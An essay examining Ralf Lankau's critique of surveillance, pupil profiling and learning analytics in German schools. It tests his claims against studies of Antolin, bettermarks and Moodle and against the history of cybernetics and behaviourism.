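# Ralf Lankau on surveillance, datafication and learning analytics in schools

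## Who Ralf Lankau is and what he objects to

Ralf Lankau is a German graphic designer, art educator and critic of digital technology in schools. He was professor of media design at Offenburg University of Applied Sciences from 2002 until he retired on 1 September 2026. Since at least 2016 he has argued that networked learning software records what pupils do, builds a profile of each pupil from the records, and uses it to steer the pupil, mainly to the benefit of the companies that supply the software. His subject is the *datafication* of school, meaning the conversion of pupils' behaviour into data that machines can store and evaluate.

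Lankau has long worked with computers. Born in Lübeck, he studied classical philology, art history, German and cultural anthropology and began teaching design in 1985, at 24, according to Hochschule Offenburg's *Passionate Educator Enters (Un)Retirement* (2026). He took his doctorate in Frankfurt in 2014, on design as a form of knowledge. In a short note on his career in *Digitalisierung und schulische Bildung*, Lankau (2016) says that he has worked digitally as a graphic designer since 1988 and has designed for the web since 1995. At Offenburg he taught screen and web design, and his research dealt with media production using open-source programs that comply with EU data protection law. Much of his case depends on what software does and what the law allows, but he trained in neither computer science nor law.

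Most of his campaigning happened outside the university. He runs the website futur-iii.de, named after a project on digital technology "between the promise of freedom and total surveillance", and he initiated and co-founded the Bündnis für humane Bildung (Alliance for Humane Education), a group of critics of digital schooling. Its members also included the psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer and the philosopher of education Matthias Burchardt. In *Schulen und Digitalisierung reloaded* (Telepolis, October 2018), Joachim Paul called the alliance the loudest voice in the debate and Lankau its spokesman. Paul meant this only partly as praise, since he was asking which of the current criticisms opened the way to anything new.

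### The software in question

A *learning platform* is a website on which teachers post worksheets and pupils hand in their work. Bavaria offers all its schools one called mebis, built on the open-source program Moodle. *Zwischen Scylla und Charybdis* reports that when schools closed in 2020, hundreds of thousands of pupils tried to reach their platform from home, and the system could not cope.

A *school cloud* keeps teaching software and files on remote servers, which pupils reach by logging in from any device. The best-known German one came from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. The Georg-Eckert-Institut, a textbook research institute in Braunschweig, wrote a brochure for teachers on how to use it. The brochure's lessons are ordinary ones in which pupils divide up a research task, rotate between work stations, or do a project in pairs.

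*Adaptive learning software* chooses a pupil's next task based on that pupil's earlier answers. In a class practising fractions, a girl who adds the denominators gets another exercise on common denominators, while a boy who has made no mistakes moves on to word problems.

*Learning analytics* means collecting and analysing data about learners to understand, predict or adjust their learning. A simple version might show a teacher that three pupils never looked at the worksheet and a fourth needed eleven attempts at one question. More ambitious versions predict who will fail. In Germany, these were still some way off when Lankau's criticism was at its loudest. Jude (2020) reviewed platforms, digital class registers and analytics in *Digitalisierung an Schulen* for the education research institute DIPF. In January 2020, DIPF was still discussing with teachers, researchers and policymakers how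 a learning analytics tool might work.

One product can combine all of this, and Lankau tends to treat it as one thing. In his account, learning analytics begins as soon as a school works with online programs in a cloud. This is too broad, because a server can store essays behind a password without analysing anybody. Whether it does depends on the particular system.

### The DigitalPakt and the school cloud

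Lankau directed his criticism at two projects. The first was the DigitalPakt Schule, a programme through which the federal government pays for school IT, although the sixteen federal states are responsible for schools. It drew criticism from several sides. Henrik Scheller, writing in APuZ (2019), a journal of the Federal Agency for Civic Education, treated the dispute over it as a symptom of unbalanced education funding. Schinzel, Stoll and Bock, in *Digitalisierung in Schulen*, accepted its aim of giving schools an IT infrastructure but objected to the assumption that buying mobile devices for pupils would be enough.

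In *Digitalisierung als De-Humanisierung von Schulen*, Lankau (2019) treated the pact as a test of whose interests count. German schools had an investment backlog of 48 billion euros and too few qualified teachers, but the country was debating fast internet, digital blackboards and tablet classes. He wrote that the promises of modern lessons, motivated pupils and better results were the same ones made in autumn 1984, when the magazine *Der Spiegel* announced on its cover that the computers were coming. The one change he saw was that computers, which in the 1980s were mainly tools for work, were now connected to a handful of very large companies whose business depends on user data.

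The second project was the school cloud, a concept the Hasso-Plattner-Institut developed with funding from the federal education ministry. When 25 schools were testing it, Land der Ideen's *School Cloud* (2017) said it would make computer rooms unnecessary, because pupils already had smartphones and tablets and schools would need only internet access and Wi-Fi. By January 2019, 96 schools were using the cloud, another 45 schools and teacher-training seminars were using a Lower Saxon version, and the Hasso-Plattner-Institut (2019) was offering its open-source code to the states as a common base. It argued that most existing educational software was outdated and awkward to use, and that states writing their own were spending tens of millions of euros, in some cases on projects that failed.

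When the pandemic came, the Hasso-Plattner-Institut opened the system to every interested school in Germany, more than a year before its planned completion. In summer 2021 Lower Saxony, Brandenburg and Thuringia took it over, with the public IT provider Dataport running it. The cloud Lankau had criticized thus went to the states rather than to a Silicon Valley company, which is a difficulty for the part of his argument that concerns profit. Höhne, Karcher and Voss (2020) also examined the cloud critically in *Wolkige Verheißungen* ("cloudy promises"), published in one of the main German education journals.

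### The argument from 2016 to 2026

Lankau had formed his central idea by 14 October 2016, when he gave evidence to a commission of the Hessian state parliament on the future of schooling. He said that networked computers have a permanent *back channel* (Rückkanal), which sends every click, swipe and keystroke to whoever operates the service. He added that they are easy to attack, so nobody can guarantee that pupils' data will stay safe. He concluded that the data protection law of the day required all schools to come off the internet, and that the only thing missing was someone to bring a lawsuit. Lankau was writing three years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, and his text is as much about surveillance by American intelligence services as by software companies.

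A few months later, in *Digitalisierung als Heilslehre*, Lankau (2017) argued that the debate was really about "control and steering". If it were about whether teachers use digital media, he wrote, it would concern a technical update, like replacing a video recorder with a DVD player. The rest of his argument depends on this distinction.

In 2018 he took this to the national press. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed three articles, the first in January under the title "The Spy in the Classroom". The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* printed a fourth in May, *Bildung statt Profilbildung* (Lankau, 2018). Its title expresses his position as a pun: *Bildung* (education in the full sense) instead of *Profilbildung* (the forming of profiles).

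Lankau makes his argument most fully in a 28-page statement he wrote for the children's commission of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, for its hearing of 16 January 2019. His thesis there has three steps.

1. **Record.** Software logs what a pupil does at the screen, down to mouse movements, and cameras and microphones can add face and voice.
2. **Profile.** From these logs the operator computes a *profile*, a stored description of one pupil that covers personality and social background as well as performance.
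3. **Steer.** The profile determines which tasks and learning paths the pupil sees next, and more generally gives its owner a means of influencing what the pupil thinks and does.

Lankau accepts that adults may agree to such a bargain, but he says it is not an option for pupils, who are minors in the school's care. He also worries about how the third step affects children over the years. Pupils can't argue with a program that hands out the next exercise, as they could with a teacher, so he fears they will get used to a technical authority that nobody questions. He thinks the software rests on an old theory of learning, which he traces to the cybernetics and behaviourism of the 1950s.

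One step does not automatically lead to the next. A platform can log every click for security and delete the logs after a week. A profile can end up as a note to the teacher, who then decides what to do. The fractions program above steers quite effectively using only a child's last ten answers. Lankau's wording hides some of this. He writes that systems "optionally" log a pupil's entire behaviour, but in the next sentence he treats the recording as a fact.

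Lankau calls the whole complex "surveillance pedagogy". The term matches "surveillance capitalism", the Harvard economist Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy built on behavioural data. *IT in Schulen*, his 2023 essay, uses the term for schools and cites an appeal he published with Burchardt in July 2020 as its source.

By then ChatGPT had arrived, and most of his essays from 2023 to 2025 dealt with it. He first denied that much had happened. In *Wenn der Computer unterrichtet*, Lankau (2024) points out that people could chat with Joseph Weizenbaum's program Eliza in 1966, and judges such tools to be counterproductive in school more often than helpful. But Eliza has little in common with current models beyond the chatting. It used a small stock of phrases and rules to turn a user's sentence around, whereas a current model can explain a proof or mark an essay. His description of the technology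 is also unreliable. In the 2023 essay he writes that ChatGPT recombines blocks of text from databases and has 1.7 billion parameters. A language model actually generates text piece by piece from learned numerical weights, and GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends, already had 175 billion of them.

Lankau also has an educational objection to chatbots that does not depend on these details. He argues that pupils can tell whether a chatbot's answer is true only if they already know something about the subject, so the tool helps those who know a lot and misleads those who know little. He calls this the Matthew principle, after the Bible verse that says whoever has will be given more. He adds that pupils must be able to rely on what they are taught, which is why thirteen of the sixteen states allow only teaching materials that the ministry has checked. He therefore considers chatbots an interesting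 topic for a lesson but of no use as a teaching aid.

On 20 April 2026 Lankau spoke at the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the party Die Linke. In his slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz oder natürliche Resilienz?* (Lankau, 2026), he still demands that no back channel carry user data out of the school and that nobody profile minors, though he now also calls the profiles "digital twins". He saw the intelligence services as the watchers in 2016 and the data economy in 2019, and he now sees them as technology billionaires with an ally in the White House. He has also added demands about life outside lessons, including no social media before the age of 16.

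Generative AI brought the open prospect of replacing teachers into the talk. Lankau quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who promises every child an infinitely patient AI tutor, and Bill Gates's forecast that great tutoring will soon not require humans. Lankau also makes a new charge of *Lernverhinderung*, the prevention of learning, because pupils who let the machine do their homework have not done it themselves. This charge is separate from surveillance. A chatbot that ran on the school's own server and stored nothing would satisfy everything he has said about back channels since 2016, but it could still write a pupil's essay.

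### Computers as tools

Lankau accepts some uses of computers in school, though his titles may suggest otherwise. In 2016 he told the Hessian commission that digital media can help adolescents and adults learn if the media are developed for that purpose and a teacher supervises their use. He said evidence was lacking that they work better than paper, because hardly any study included a control group learning the same material by traditional means. In 2019 he proposed that pupils program small, cheap computers from the sixth or seventh year and later edit films on machines that are connected to one another but not to the internet. The title of one of his 2021 essays, "Tool in the Classroom Instead of Cure-All", describes his position fairly well.

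Lankau judges a device by whether it sends out data about the person using it. By this test, a laptop with an open-source video editor is acceptable, but a tablet app that sends usage data to its maker is not, however good its exercises are. He reduces this to a single demand on the slide headed "Fazit" (conclusion) in the 2026 talk, that IT and AI must be steerable and human beings must not be.

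But the test does not account for everything he wants. He would keep all screens out of nurseries and primary schools, even screens that send no data to anyone, because he thinks young children must first be at home in the physical world and learn to read, write and calculate by hand. This is a claim about child development, so better data protection could not answer it, and someone who rejects it can still share his objection to the back channel. Opinion was divided even on the political left, where he found some of his audience. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's volume on the DigitalPakt, Heinemann's *Digitalpakt und die Folgen*, includes both Lankau's chapter and an essay by Rosemarie Hein whose title translates as "No digital education is no solution either".

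## From a pupil's clicks to a profile, and who gains from it

The process Lankau describes begins with a login, because a program that adjusts to individual pupils has to identify who is using it. Each pupil signs in under a personal ID, so the operator can link everything that happens in the session to that child. In the 2024 essay, Lankau compares this with a textbook. Readers of a textbook choose what to read and what to skip, and the book keeps no record of what they skipped, whereas the program sets the content, the order and the tasks.

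Next, pupils are recorded by camera and microphone as well as through their clicks and keystrokes. Lankau writes in the 2019 statement that the purpose is to measure emotions, attention, stress and willingness to work along with performance. The operator then adds data from outside the lesson. By 2024 these include browser histories, location data and records of whom somebody contacts, how often and for how long. He considers such metadata far more revealing than the messages themselves, which he calls mostly trivial.

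The operator computes the profile from all this data. Lankau also calls the profile a "digital twin", an engineering term for a computer model of a particular machine that is fed with its sensor data and used to test changes before making them. Lankau applies the idea to people. In his account, whoever holds the twin can predict what a pupil will do and test how the pupil would react. The profile is ultimately used to tailor tasks and, beyond the lesson, to influence behaviour. He calls the friendlier form of this influence "nudging" and the less friendly one "persuasive technology".

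Logins and stored answers are everyday features of school software. The later stages in Lankau's account need more proof, and for them he relies mainly on two supporters of the technology.

### Meinel and Ifenthaler

Christoph Meinel directed the Hasso Plattner Institute while it was developing the school cloud. Lankau quotes a 2020 post from the cloud's blog in which Meinel explains how interactive learning systems work. Once a pupil logs in, the system can link all interactions to that pupil, compare them with the behavioural data of every other learner who has ever logged in, and steer what follows towards the learning goal. Meinel thought such a system could address each pupil's weaknesses far more precisely than a teacher can in front of a class.

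This is good evidence for the mechanism, because Meinel, the head of the institute that built the cloud, describes login, recording, comparison and steering, and presents them as advantages. But he was writing about what interactive learning systems can do, not about what the cloud did with every worksheet stored on it. He also mentions only a learning goal, not personality, friends or emotions. The title of his post in Lankau's bibliography translates as "Individualisation: protecting pupils' educational data", but the excerpt doesn't mention protection.

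Dirk Ifenthaler, a professor at the University of Mannheim, supplies the longer list. In the passage that Lankau quotes, learning analytics would draw on:

- the learner's interests, prior knowledge, grades, test results, level of competence and sociodemographic data
- the learner's personal network, interactions and social media preferences
- current events, location, emotions and motivation

Lankau concludes that learning analytics produces complete learning and personality profiles and also evaluates pupils' social background. The passage doesn't support this as a description of schools. Ifenthaler introduces the list with "im Idealfall" (ideally), so it sets out what researchers would like to have. The list comes from a 2016 article he wrote with C. Schumacher, and the article's title limits it to higher education, where the learners are adults. Lankau applies it to school clouds, even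 though he calls the full logging optional. The cameras and microphones are his addition to the quoted list, but it's hard to see how anyone would measure emotions in real time without something like them.

The list does show an ambition to use data on pupils' friendships and moods. A researcher who considers such data useful will ask for it if a system makes it available, and Lankau is right to want an answer before that happens.

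### Personality from clicks

In 2024 Lankau made the profile more specific. He wrote that personalised user data allow an operator to calculate a person's scores on the five-factor model, the most widely used description of personality in psychology. The model places people on five scales:

- openness to new experience
- conscientiousness
- extraversion
- agreeableness
- neuroticism, or emotional stability when read the other way round

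Psychologists usually get the scores from a questionnaire on which people rate statements about themselves. Lankau writes, without giving a source, that the scores, which range from −5 to +5, give a precise picture of someone's personality, resilience, willingness to perform, social behaviour and sexual preferences.

Computers can predict these scores to some extent. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) predicted them from the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers and compared the predictions with the volunteers' questionnaire results. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a useless one, ranged from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness. Youyou Wu, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) also used likes and reached an average correlation of 0.56, higher than the 0.49 for predictions by the volunteers' friends. Clemens Stachl and colleagues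 (2020) used a month of smartphone records from 624 volunteers and found correlations of roughly 0.4 at best.

A correlation of 0.4 is informative but doesn't give a precise picture of a person. A program with that accuracy would correctly pick the more extraverted of two randomly chosen people about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. An advertiser who addresses millions of people can make money from that advantage, but it is too unreliable for a school that wants to judge one child.

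The kind of data matters as well. Likes and phone records come from people's free time and cover music, friends, politics and sleep. The 2013 study could also distinguish gay from straight men in 88 percent of cases, but it did so directly from the likes, without using the five personality scores. A maths program records that a boy adds fractions badly and works on Sunday evenings, which may reveal a little about his conscientiousness. To build a profile close to the one Lankau describes, the operator would have to combine these records with outside data, such as data from the boy's phone. Lankau describes this step but doesn't show that any supplier to German schools takes it.

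A child whom a program wrongly labels as unstable or lazy may suffer more from the profile than one whom it describes correctly. Lankau stresses how exact the profiles are and gives little attention to this danger.

### What three systems record

Gathering data on learners to adapt lessons to them is not new, as the teachers' union GEW pointed out in its introduction to a lecture on learning analytics by the sociologist Hartong (2019). The union gave the class test as an example. Software changes how much a school records, how long the record lasts and who can see it. Studies of three systems in German schools give some idea of the scale.

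**Antolin** is a reading programme from the publisher Westermann. Förschler and Hartong (2021), in *Wie wirkmächtig sind datenbasierte Lernplattformen?*, put its reach at more than 85 percent of primary schools in February 2020, so it is the first learning platform many German children use. The child reads a book, usually on paper, and then takes an online multiple-choice quiz about it. The platform stores the points and the time taken. According to an Antolin product sheet, teachers get an overview of which books the children have read, how many, and whether they understood them.

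The data are less informative than this promise suggests. In a chapter of Hartong and Renz (2024), *Digitale Lerntechnologien*, Hartong reports on a walkthrough of Antolin's screens, 14 interviews with teachers, parents and the provider, and 154 posts from parents' forums. Antolin counts each completed quiz as a book read. Some parents answered the questions for their children, and people put solutions on YouTube. In one class, all the children did their quizzes through a single account, apparently without the teacher's knowledge, so a "digital twin" of that account would not describe any one child. Some teachers still let the results count towards grades.

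Antolin also steers children, even without a personality profile. Pupils lose points for wrong answers and work against the clock unless the teacher changes the settings, and few of the teachers interviewed knew they could. Teachers and parents noticed that children's attention moved from the story to the score, even in a class where the teacher deliberately never mentioned the points. Hartong concludes that the design strongly regulates how people use the platform but doesn't determine it, since some teachers treat Antolin as a voluntary extra and others read the scores aloud.

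This supports Lankau's worry about influence better than his own evidence does. His 2024 essay opens with Isaac Asimov's story about a mechanical teacher that instructs a girl at home, and towards the end Lankau writes that Asimov's learning machine can now hack brains. For this he cites an interview in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari explains why he owns no smartphone. Harari was talking about the people who design phones to hold our attention. A quiz with points is much simpler, and every child gets the same one.

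**bettermarks**, a maths program, comes closer to what Lankau has in mind. Nearly 800 schools in Germany, Austria and Switzerland were using it when Weich, Deny and colleagues (2021) examined it in *Adaptive Lernsysteme zwischen Optimierung und Kritik*. It is built on a network of interdependent learning goals. For instance, a pupil should be able to add fractions with the same denominator before trying fractions with different ones. When a pupil keeps failing at one goal, the program registers a "knowledge gap" and supplies an exercise to close it. The profile is therefore a list of mathematical skills that the pupil has or lacks. Weich and colleagues, who worked from the program's screens and the company's videos, think fixed rules most likely choose the exercises.

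Teachers can see which tasks each pupil has done, how well, and which gaps remain for each pupil and for the class. They can also overrule the program by deleting a gap from a pupil's profile if they have gone through the topic with her and are satisfied that she understands it. The pupil can't do this herself, so Lankau's point about an authority that pupils cannot argue with holds for her while she is alone with the program, but not for the school.

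The people Weich and colleagues interviewed about adaptive software in general worried about observers much closer to them than Silicon Valley companies. One teacher said that pupils behave differently once they notice somebody is testing them and keeping the results. Pupils disliked the idea that classmates might see who was falling behind.

The adults can misread the numbers too. In one of the company's videos, a founder of bettermarks says that pupils in Uruguay close 70 percent of all knowledge gaps within a week, and concludes from this that 70 percent of pupils catch up on their own. That doesn't follow, because a few pupils may have most of the remaining gaps.

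LMS.lernen.hamburg is a Moodle-based learning platform that Hamburg's school authority gives schools for free. Nina Brandau, who writes about it in the volume by Hartong and Renz, cites surveys in which 11.8 percent of German teachers used such platforms in at least some lessons in 2018 and 61 percent used them in classroom teaching in 2021. She followed four Hamburg schools as they set up the system and examined how much they could still shape after technical and political decisions had fixed part of the design.

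Moodle in its standard form logs which user opened which page and when, and teachers can check who has opened a worksheet or handed in an essay. It doesn't track mouse movements or switch on the camera, and it leaves the choice of tasks to the teacher. It includes an analytics function that predicts which students are likely to drop out, but an administrator has to activate it. One school can therefore use Moodle only to keep records while another also uses it to make predictions, and knowing that the platform is open source isn't enough to tell which.

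None of the three studies found a system that records faces and voices or calculates personality. But they looked mainly at what users see, so they can't rule out that the systems send data elsewhere without users noticing.

### Who gains

Lankau is sure that they do leave. In the 2019 statement, he names two groups that profit. One is the "global education industries", which he says want to privatise schooling on the Anglo-American model. Education researchers use the same term for the international business in tests, teaching materials and school software. The other is the data economy, for which every user is a permanent donor of data. In 2024 he added a German example, the Forum Bildung Digitalisierung, an association of private foundations, some of them tied to telecommunications companies such as Vodafone and Telekom. He accuses it of dismissing whether computers improve lessons as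 the wrong question.

Lankau draws on Zuboff for the theory behind this. He takes her 1988 book on computers at work to mean that digital systems are by nature systems of control. But Zuboff also argued there that the data a machine produces can give workers a better understanding of their own work, if managers let them see it. In her later theory of surveillance capitalism, she distinguishes between data that a company needs to improve its service and surplus data that it uses to make predictions to sell to others. Lankau treats these two uses of data as one, though the evidence for them differs a good deal.

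**Selling data, or access to pupils,** is the gain Lankau has most in mind, and there is solid evidence of something similar outside Germany. *"How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?"* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) examined more than 160 products that 49 governments had endorsed for online lessons during the pandemic. Almost nine in ten handled data in ways that endangered or violated children's rights. Many passed data to outside companies, most of them in advertising. In December 2022, the American testing group Internet Safety Labs reported that 96 percent of the apps it had checked in US schools shared children's data with third parties, though these can include harmless technical contractors.

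In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Edmodo, a learning platform that was free for teachers, had collected children's data without valid parental consent and used it for advertising. The settlement included a penalty of six million dollars. Lankau cites UNESCO's 2023 report on technology in education to argue against leaving the choice of media to suppliers. The report repeated the figure from Human Rights Watch and added that only 16 percent of countries guarantee data privacy in education by law.

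These findings support Lankau's demand to cut the back channel. They don't confirm the whole path he describes from clicks to profile, because the advertising companies typically received identifiers, locations and records of visits, which let them recognise a child's device elsewhere on the internet. They didn't need the child's mistakes in fractions or a computed personality. The trackers were also a result of how the apps were built and financed, and a state that pays for a platform has less reason to include them. It may still do so through carelessness, since many of the products Human Rights Watch criticised came from governments.

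One of Lankau's remedies fits badly with this. In the 2019 statement he demands that the rights to data belong to users, and that companies ask and pay for it. A few lines earlier he demands that nobody use learning software to build profiles of pupils. If a profile of a twelve-year-old is wrong in itself, a fee doesn't make it right, and poorer families would have the strongest reason to accept the money.

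**Improving the product** is a more ordinary gain. With Meinel's comparison with all other learners, for example, every pupil's mistakes would help the software deal with the next pupil. Pupils may benefit as well as the supplier, but the company with the most users gets the most data, and newcomers will find it hard to catch up. There is little sign that bettermarks uses pupils' data this way, if its rules are as fixed as Weich and colleagues suppose. Antolin's users contribute content as well as data. About 70 percent of its quizzes come from teachers and parents, whom the publisher doesn't pay.

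**Tying schools to a supplier** requires no profile, and it seems to me the best supported of the three gains in Germany. Hartong found that where a school uses Antolin heavily or makes it compulsory, new teachers become users almost automatically. Antolin is also increasingly available as a module inside larger systems such as itslearning, which Bremen and Schleswig-Holstein have adopted statewide. Lankau saw this kind of dependence early. He compares the cloud with the mainframes of the 1940s to 1970s, when users had to log in to a central computer to work with their own files. An offline program would also tie schools to its supplier if no other program could read its files, so the file format matters in a contract as well as the back channel.

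Others besides companies have an interest in the records. The GEW's introduction to Hartong's lecture links learning analytics to a new way of governing education through data, in which the users are ministries and school authorities. Weich and colleagues point out that head teachers or parents could judge a teacher by the number of open "knowledge gaps" in the class. Hamburg's authority could learn a great deal about its schools from its platform without selling anything.

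## The theory of learning he finds in the software

Lankau would object even to a program that kept all its records inside the school. He sees cybernetics and behaviourism behind such software, and he thinks these theories misdescribe how people learn. Finding out what platforms record can't settle this part of the dispute, because a program can teach badly without sending data to anyone.

### Thermostats and teaching machines

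*Cybernetics* is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, which Lankau explains with a thermostat. The device measures the room temperature, compares it with the set temperature, opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference, and then measures again. Wiener applied the same model to organisms and societies, and Lankau objects to this step.

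*Behaviourism* explains learning by observable behaviour and its consequences. B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist whom Lankau calls a biologist, trained pigeons by rewarding movements that came gradually closer to the one he wanted. In the 1950s he adapted the method for schools as *programmed learning*. A machine showed the pupil a short sentence with a missing word, the pupil wrote it in, and the machine revealed the right answer. The steps were so small that pupils nearly always answered correctly, which served as their reward.

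Lankau believes adaptive software revives both. In the 2024 essay he argues that the software's makers fix the learning goal and the paths to it, so "individualisation" affects only the number and variety of the steps in between. He says that because the software can mark only answers it can check, learning shrinks to knowledge pupils can repeat on demand.

In the fractions program, the girl who adds the denominators may get four extra exercises and the boy none. They reach the same goal by a route the publisher laid out, and she can't ask why adding the denominators is wrong. Like Lankau, Klier sees a resemblance to Skinner. *Neurowissenschaftliche Mythen und analoge Dogmen zum digitalen Lernen* groups Skinner's method with e-learning programs and multiple-choice tests under the heading "knowledge Taylorism", after the splitting of factory work into small operations.

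A feedback loop is not a fault in itself, though. A teacher also measures, compares and corrects when she marks a class test, finds that half the class can't add fractions and goes over the topic again. She can look at the pupils' working as well as their answers, and decide that the test was bad.

### The pedagogical triangle

Lankau's own model is the "pedagogical triangle" of teacher, learner and subject, a standard figure in German teaching theory. He says that teacher and learner must be present and turned towards each other, and that media may supplement their work. Without the teacher, only "media-based instruction" remains. He accepts this for advanced and disciplined learners, but thinks few children or adolescents can manage it.

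Lankau takes Socrates as his model for the conversation between teacher and pupils. The teacher asks questions, and the pupils work out answers in their own words and so learn to argue. In *Human intelligence and autonomy* (2025), he argues that this requires a human teacher because "You can't have a discussion with a machine."

The best-known Socratic lesson fits his contrast only partly. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to double the area of a square. The boy doubles the side, sees that this quadruples the area, tries another length and fails again. Socrates then draws the diagonal, and the boy recognises it as the side of the doubled square. Socrates knows the goal from the start and leads the boy there, much as a curriculum or a program would. But unlike Skinner's machine, he can respond to the particular mistake the boy makes.

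Lankau's definition of teaching also requires two people to be present. By that definition, no software can teach, however good, but pupils may still learn from it.

### Three right answers

*Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a common method in adaptive software, shows how far his description holds. Albert Corbett and John Anderson (1994) set it out in *Knowledge tracing*, using a program that taught students to write computer code. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, and Lankau doesn't use it. A pupil is practising one skill, simplifying fractions, and the program works with four probabilities:

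- 0.40 that she has the skill before the first task (the prior)
- 0.10 that she gives a wrong answer although she has the skill (a slip)
- 0.20 that she gives a right answer although she lacks it (a guess)
- 0.10 that she acquires the skill while doing a task (the learning rate)

She answers the first task correctly. The probability that she has the skill and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The probability that she lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The program therefore estimates the probability that she has the skill at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. She may also have learned something from the task, so it adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25 and arrives at 0.775. Two more right answers produce the following estimates:

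| Task | Estimate before | After the right answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.989 |

If the makers set the mastery threshold at 0.95, she moves on after the third task. A wrong answer on that task would have lowered the estimate to 0.716, and the software would have given her more exercises.

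This supports Lankau in an important respect, because the calculation uses only whether an answer is right or wrong. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and the estimate rises even though she hasn't understood how to simplify fractions. She also has no say in the skill or the threshold. The feedback loop works like a thermostat's, with the threshold of 0.95 as the set temperature.

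The theory behind the program is not Skinner's, however. The program estimates whether the pupil has the skill, which nobody can observe directly, and allows for misleading answers. Strict behaviourists avoided explaining behaviour by such hidden states. Anderson was a cognitive psychologist, and his field had developed largely in opposition to behaviourism. A program can therefore reduce learning to right and wrong answers without being based on the theory Lankau blames for it.

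### Skinner and Wiener

Lankau's account of how behaviourism and cybernetics were related changes from text to text. Lankau (2019) presents behaviourism and programmed learning as the 1950s form of steering people by cybernetic models, which makes Skinner's method an offshoot of Wiener's. In the 2023 essay, he writes that Wiener cooperated with Skinner. But in *Die ich rief, die Geister, werd ich nun nicht los …* (2023), he writes that their followers competed for authority in the early 1950s, a claim he repeated in 2024. A year later, he wrote that cybernetics was intended to enable programmed learning.

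The dates are evidence against the idea that Skinner's work derives from Wiener's. Skinner published *The Behavior of Organisms* in 1938, ten years before Wiener's book, and John B. Watson had launched behaviourism in 1913. Lankau gives no source for the cooperation, and there is no known joint work by the two men. The version with two separate camps is closest to the historical record.

Lankau himself cites evidence that the wish to automate teaching is older than cybernetics. He draws on a short history of teaching machines by the media historian Claus Pias and quotes the psychologist Sidney Pressey, who complained in 1926 that education was the least efficient undertaking conceivable. Pressey had built a machine with four keys for multiple-choice questions. In one setting, it moved on to the next question only after the pupil had pressed the right key.

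Joachim Paul attacks this part of the argument in *Anti-Aufklärung?* (2018). He names Lankau and Burchardt, both founding members of the Alliance for Humane Education, as experts who use "cybernetics" as a polemical term in parliamentary hearings. He finds some of their positions on schools worth considering, but says that the early cyberneticians criticised behaviourism.

He relies on a 1943 paper by Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow that introduced feedback and goal-directed behaviour. According to Paul, behaviourists thought in chains of stimulus and response, which goals don't fit into. A tennis player reacts to the ball, but a good one also anticipates the opponent and plans the next stroke. Paul therefore agrees with the historian Albert Müller that the paper was an implicit attack on behaviourism.

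The paper was more favourable to behaviourism than that. In its opening lines the three men said their first goal was to define "the behavioristic study of natural events". Paul also quotes a 1942 letter in which Wiener called behaviourism "an established method" and complained only that nobody had properly analysed the possible types of behaviour. He seems to have wanted to extend the method more than to overthrow it. The tennis example is also a stronger objection to Watson than to Skinner, who explained behaviour by its consequences as well as by what preceded it.

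Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, supports Paul's case better. In a 1971 address to the American Society for Cybernetics, he said that most schooling aims to "trivialise" children, producing predictable citizens by removing the inner states that make people unpredictable and creative. He saw this most clearly in examinations, which allow only questions with known answers, and he called such questions illegitimate. Here a leading cybernetician comes close to Lankau's own complaint about teaching to the test. The address shows that cybernetics could lead to a critique of schooling, but it came too late to show what the field's founders thought in the 1940s.

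Lankau knows that Wiener had doubts. In 2016 he told the Hessian parliament that Wiener had asked whether the atom bomb or the computer was more dangerous and had been unable to say. Lankau dated the book, *Cybernetics*, to 1946, but it appeared in 1948. In its introduction Wiener did compare the new technology with the bomb, calling it "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". Lankau also cites Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) as a warning against the inhumane use of people, but adds that the models were by then "in the world". He can therefore object to a use of cybernetics without treating the whole field as a plan to control people, though he seldom makes this distinction.

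### What is left without the family tree

Adaptive software could share the faults of programmed learning even if Wiener's and Skinner's ideas were unconnected. Paul criticises Lankau, but he too describes the systems of today's large IT companies as simple input-output systems that suck in data. He thinks critics like Lankau weaken their own case by blaming cybernetics, since cyberneticians supply some of the best arguments against such systems.

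Karcher (2020), in *Die (kybernetische) Bändigung des Zufalls*, makes a more careful case for the connection. He distinguishes learning analytics from the programmed instruction of the 1960s, which looks rigid and far too linear today, whereas learning analytics is supposed to give pupils more freedom and responsibility. He considers its picture of the pupil cybernetic. In that picture, pupils are the sum of the data recorded about them, and enough data would make their future learning calculable. He calls such pupils "trivial machines", a term he takes from von Foerster.

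Karcher draws the parallel with Wiener's war work rather than with Skinner. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim at where a plane will be when the shell arrives, and Wiener tried to calculate that position from the plane's path so far. Learning analytics likewise uses a pupil's record to predict, for instance, whether she will fail a course.

He fears two consequences in particular. The first is that when pupils fall short, the failure will appear to be theirs. The sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Karl Eberhard Schorr argued in 1979 that teachers can't know reliably which method will produce which result in a class. Karcher says that learning analytics sidesteps this problem by showing pupils the gap between where they are and where they should be, and leaving them to close it. The second is that predictions from past results may reinforce the link between social background and success at school.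 This would conflict with *Bildung*, which includes the promise that a child can turn out differently from what her origins suggest.

Karcher calls all this speculative, because learning analytics was not yet established in Germany. Much also depends on how teachers use a prediction. A teacher who treats 0.945 as a hint to look at a pupil's exercise book has not reduced the pupil to data.

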